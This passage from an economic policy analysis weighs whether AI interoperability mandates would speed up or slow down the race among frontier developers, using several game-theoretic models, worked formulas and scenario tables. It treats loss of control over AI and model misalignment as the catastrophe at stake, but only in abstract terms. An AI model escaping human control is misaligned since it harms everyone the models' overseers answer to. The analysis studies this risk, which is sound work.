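A mandate could change the prize in such a race, meaning how much more the winner earns than the losers. It could also change the race's sensitivity, meaning how much a small lead affects who wins. A lottery has an enormous prize but no sensitivity, so nobody gains by buying a ticket sooner. In AI, thinner margins would shrink the prize, but customers who switch immediately to the best model could make the race more sensitive.

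Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has a separate number for each. Every developer chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer goes beyond an unknown threshold, all of them suffer a catastrophe that costs each one 1. Winning is worth *w* and losing is worth nothing. When *N* developers are level, the temptation to loosen restrictions is

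sensitivity × (*N* − 1) × *w* ÷ (*N* × (*N* + *w*))

With two developers and a prize as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the temptation is 0.167 times the sensitivity. If the prize is a tenth as large, the multiplier falls to 0.024, so a contest about seven times as sensitive would produce the same temptation as before. Polborn proves more generally that if the contest is sensitive enough, every developer drops its restrictions entirely, however small the prize. Supporters of easier switching therefore can't assume that developers would race less in a market with thin margins.

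Polborn also concludes that recklessness is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join, since each is less likely to win. By the formula, this holds only if the value of winning is less than the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth three times that loss, going from two developers to three raises the temptation from 0.30 to 0.33.

### More rivals or poorer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper co-written by Polborn, is less encouraging about extra competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

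Mandates are more likely to affect how much each firm has to spend than how many firms there are. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it reduces the danger only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Below that level, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI and can use extra resources for safety as well as capability, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. Above it, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race because a rival's catastrophe would hit them whether or not they competed. Extra resources then make catastrophe more likely.

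A margin squeeze takes resources away from developers, so these results apply in reverse. It would delay AGI whether the market has few developers or many. With few developers, it would also make AGI more dangerous when it came, as critics of mandates expect, but in a crowded market it would make AGI safer.

Nobody has estimated the critical number for real developers. It can't be inferred from their public statements either, because a company that expects to gain from AGI might still prefer a slower race. A severe squeeze could also drive the weakest developer out of the market. In this model, having fewer firms lowers the danger if total resources stay the same, but a squeeze would shrink them, so the net effect is unclear. A small price cut would hardly matter to a company as well funded as Anthropic.

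### What a developer demands for a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a numerical model of a future race between three developers. The race starts when each has an AI model that automates machine learning engineering, and ends when AI models surpass human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, and a catastrophe at one developer ruins them all.

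If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by *e*^κ, where κ is the sensitivity of the contest. In the base case κ is 0.075, so a one-month head start improves the odds by about 8%, and a 12-month head start multiplies them by about 2.5.

Suppose one developer considers arriving a month later than planned:

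1. It waits a month longer for its money. At the assumed discount rate, this costs 0.25% of what it expects to earn.
2. Its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three. That costs it 0.05*B* out of an expected 2*B*, or 2.5%.
3. The delay therefore costs 2.75% in total.
4. Only a third of the danger comes from this developer. For its own delay to be worthwhile, a month's delay by all three would have to reduce the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

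The general formula for this hurdle is *N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The prize is 3*B* out of a total of 6*B*, so π is 0.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 8.3% a month, as before.

If a common rule slowed all three developers equally, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because one of them would win the prize at any pace and together they would bear all the danger they caused. When they race, the developers demand 33 times as much safety for each month of delay.

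The 8.3% is cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's danger, which differs slightly from a probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, removing that much hazard lowers it to about 73%. So in the base case, each developer accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two points.

| Scenario | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
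|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as sensitive | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as sensitive | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Prize cut from 3*B* to *B* | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or all findings published at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

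Only the product of κ and π affects the pace, so halving the sensitivity has the same effect as cutting the prize by two-thirds. A mandate that doubled the sensitivity would therefore have to cut the prize by two-thirds just to keep the race from speeding up. If a mandate reduced the prize and ordinary profits by the same percentage, π and the pace would stay the same. Lower margins slow this race only if they reduce the winner's extra profits by a larger percentage than everyone's ordinary profits.

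Whether a mandate would raise or lower κ is less clear. Gan says arriving first might not determine who leads, partly because customers can switch to a later model, which suggests that easier switching lowers κ. The short leads in the earlier illustration also fit a lower κ, but the long leads fit a higher one.

Even a small change in κ could matter. In variants that leave the technology unchanged, raising κ by about 9% increases research's share of computing from 50% to 75%, and lowering it by about 19% cuts that share to 25%. The chance of catastrophe changes less, to 79% with the higher κ and 66% with the lower one.

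Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that extra rivals speed up the race, at least in the main version of Gan's model. Two developers would spend 11% of their computing on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95% and face an 81% chance. However, Gan gives each new developer its own computers instead of dividing a fixed pool.

### Full publication and the White House Accord

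Full publication is the most surprising entry in the table. If every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, nobody can get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry and increases the danger, so the developer's share of the harm matches its share of the benefit. The developers then slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

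An interoperability mandate would do much less than this, because it would make it easier for customers to switch but leave each developer's findings secret. Full interchangeability could therefore end the race in this model, even if a partial version, with easier switching but unequal AI systems, made it faster.

In practice, developers would publish with delays and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't apply to criminals who use published methods to build a weapon. The model also doesn't account for who would pay for expensive research that competitors could copy the same day.

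The White House Accord covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so it leaves the hurdle at 8.3%. It could still reduce the risk of catastrophe by making developers do more safety work. If all three raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, that risk would fall from 75% to 54%, though they would also race faster, raising capability research to 75% of their computing. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

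One developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

All these numbers describe scenarios, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The contest's large role therefore comes partly from this assumption.

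The effect of easier switching on the race's pace also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Gan attributes the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule to two causes, the contest itself and each developer counting only part of the danger. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing these causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference at a 75% chance of catastrophe and 44% at a 25% chance. When the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, because impatience and shared danger would already push developers beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5–10%, though for broader questions. Someone who accepts estimates that low has less reason to think rules on switching would change the pace.

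Two of the model's omissions matter more for mandates. Customers bring in no revenue during the race, so losing them can't leave a developer short of money. Each developer's safety share is also fixed unless Gan changes it for everyone, so lower margins can't reduce it. The model can help show whether easier switching makes developers hurry, but it can't test the claim that lower margins would leave too little money for safety work.

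### Whether rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace for the whole race and never react to each other, whereas real developers watch their rivals closely. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that enforcing such an agreement would be very hard. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and the heads of other leading developers soon supported the idea.

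Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves, staying level with safety research, without a government forcing them. In their setup, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and the danger begins once the leading AI model gets ahead of it.

The answer depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

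α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing becomes possible once the danger reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing stops being stable once it exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss switching, but α and β would probably both rise if customers moved more readily to the better model. The table assumes that *g* is 0.5 and that switching only moves customers between the two firms.

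| | α | β | Pacing is possible from | Racing is stable up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder switching | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Easier switching | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

In this example, easier switching can leave the firms stuck in a race, though a slowdown is still possible. At a danger of 1.1, pacing is the only stable choice when switching is hard. Easy switching makes racing stable too, so the firms need some way to reassure each other that they will pace.

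Secrecy makes that harder. A firm that breaks an informal agreement can build a lead before its rival sees the new model. If *g* is 0.5, racing undetected for half a year gives it a lead of a quarter of a year's progress. If both firms then race, its profits will be about 28% higher with β at 1, and about 45% higher with β at 1.5, than if the two were level. A firm gains more from cheating when customers move readily to the leader, so its rival would have to discover the cheating sooner for an agreement to survive.

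Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking developers' unreleased models. But as Gan notes, the White House Accord doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results.

Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. Developers may feel less pressure if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are nearly level. Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge of everyone's abilities made the race more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead was very likely to decide the winner. If easier switching made small leads that decisive, openness about abilities could increase the danger unless developers also had a way to respond to cheating.

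Researchers disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because every competitor faces the loss, so it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer, including itself, so a large enough danger does restrain it. The effect in practice probably depends on whether another developer would soon release an equally dangerous model.

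### Thin margins in models of racing

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a related paper by the same two economists, helps explain when thinner margins would push developers further. In its model, each firm develops its technology until it stops for good. A firm keeps going as long as the percentage that further development adds to its profits exceeds the added risk of losing them all.

If the firms divide a market according to whose technology is better, they race further when their shares are more sensitive to differences in technology. In one example, doubling this sensitivity raises the furthest point they might reach from about 3.5 to 4.7 on the model's scale. Halving all profits has no effect, because each firm has half as much to gain by racing but also half as much to lose in a disaster.

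This explains why the models differ on how the size of the prize affects safety. In Polborn's model, developers fear a catastrophe that would harm them equally however profitable they are, so a smaller prize makes them more careful. A company that fears only for its own profits has less to protect when they shrink, so it becomes less careful. Developers' leaders presumably also care about surviving, which makes Polborn's assumption reasonable for the worst disasters. For a disaster that would only bankrupt the industry, it seems better to assume that companies fear only for their profits.

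Another example in Fudenberg and Koh's paper gives critics of mandates more support. Firms there compete by lowering their costs. When they already earn a lot on each sale, a further cost cut raises profit by a smaller percentage, so they stop earlier. By the formulas for the simplest version, halving the starting profit per unit from 1.33 to 0.67 moves the furthest point they reach from 0.59 to 1.10. But profit falls here because customers want the product less, not because they can switch more easily. The example supports the general idea that firms with high profits per sale push less hard, but it is little evidence about the effect of a portability rule.

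### How much of the race is for customers

Easier switching can change the pace of the race only to the extent that developers are competing for customers. They may also want to reach AGI first because they expect it to bring lasting power, and governments may want their own country's developers to win.

A RAND report describes how an early lead in AGI could become permanent. A company with better AI sells more of it, reinvests the income in its next model and gets further ahead, until its competitors can no longer catch up. Portable data could slow this process by letting customers leave the company before its lead grows too large. It could also speed up the process by making it easier for customers to switch to the leader, giving it most of the market's revenue at once.

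National rivalry hardly depends on customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in the United States or China might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Another RAND report uses a model of such races to predict that incentives will favor speed until countries create ways to coordinate. A rule that lets a retailer take its refund transcripts to another provider does not affect officials' fear of falling behind.

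Developers often defend their pace by arguing that if they don't build AGI, someone worse will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. But if the danger is high enough, each side may prefer to stop as long as the other stops too, as in *Racing to Ruin*. Trust and inspection could then slow the race without changing how anyone sells AI.

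In Gan's formula, the effect of a mandate depends on how much of the contest is competition for customers. The contest contributes 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle. If competition for customers accounts for a quarter of the contest and a mandate makes that part 20% stronger, the whole contest becomes 5% stronger and the hurdle rises by about 0.4 points. That is a little over half the change that moved research from 50% to 75% of computing. If competition for customers accounted for the whole contest, the hurdle would rise by 1.5 points, more than twice the change needed for that shift. The shares and the 20% are guesses, and the mandate could just as well weaken the contest.

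Developers' spending doesn't reveal the shares either. Anthropic expects to sell the models that its research produces, so its large research budget doesn't show that it cares more about reaching AGI than about sales.

The motives would be easier to tell apart if developers stopped selling their best models. A company might keep a model to itself because using it to speed up research is worth more than renting it out. CNAS warns that such internal use can be less transparent and create risks of misuse and misalignment that governments struggle to manage. Customers can't switch away from a model the company doesn't sell, so a portability rule wouldn't directly affect how fast the company developed it.
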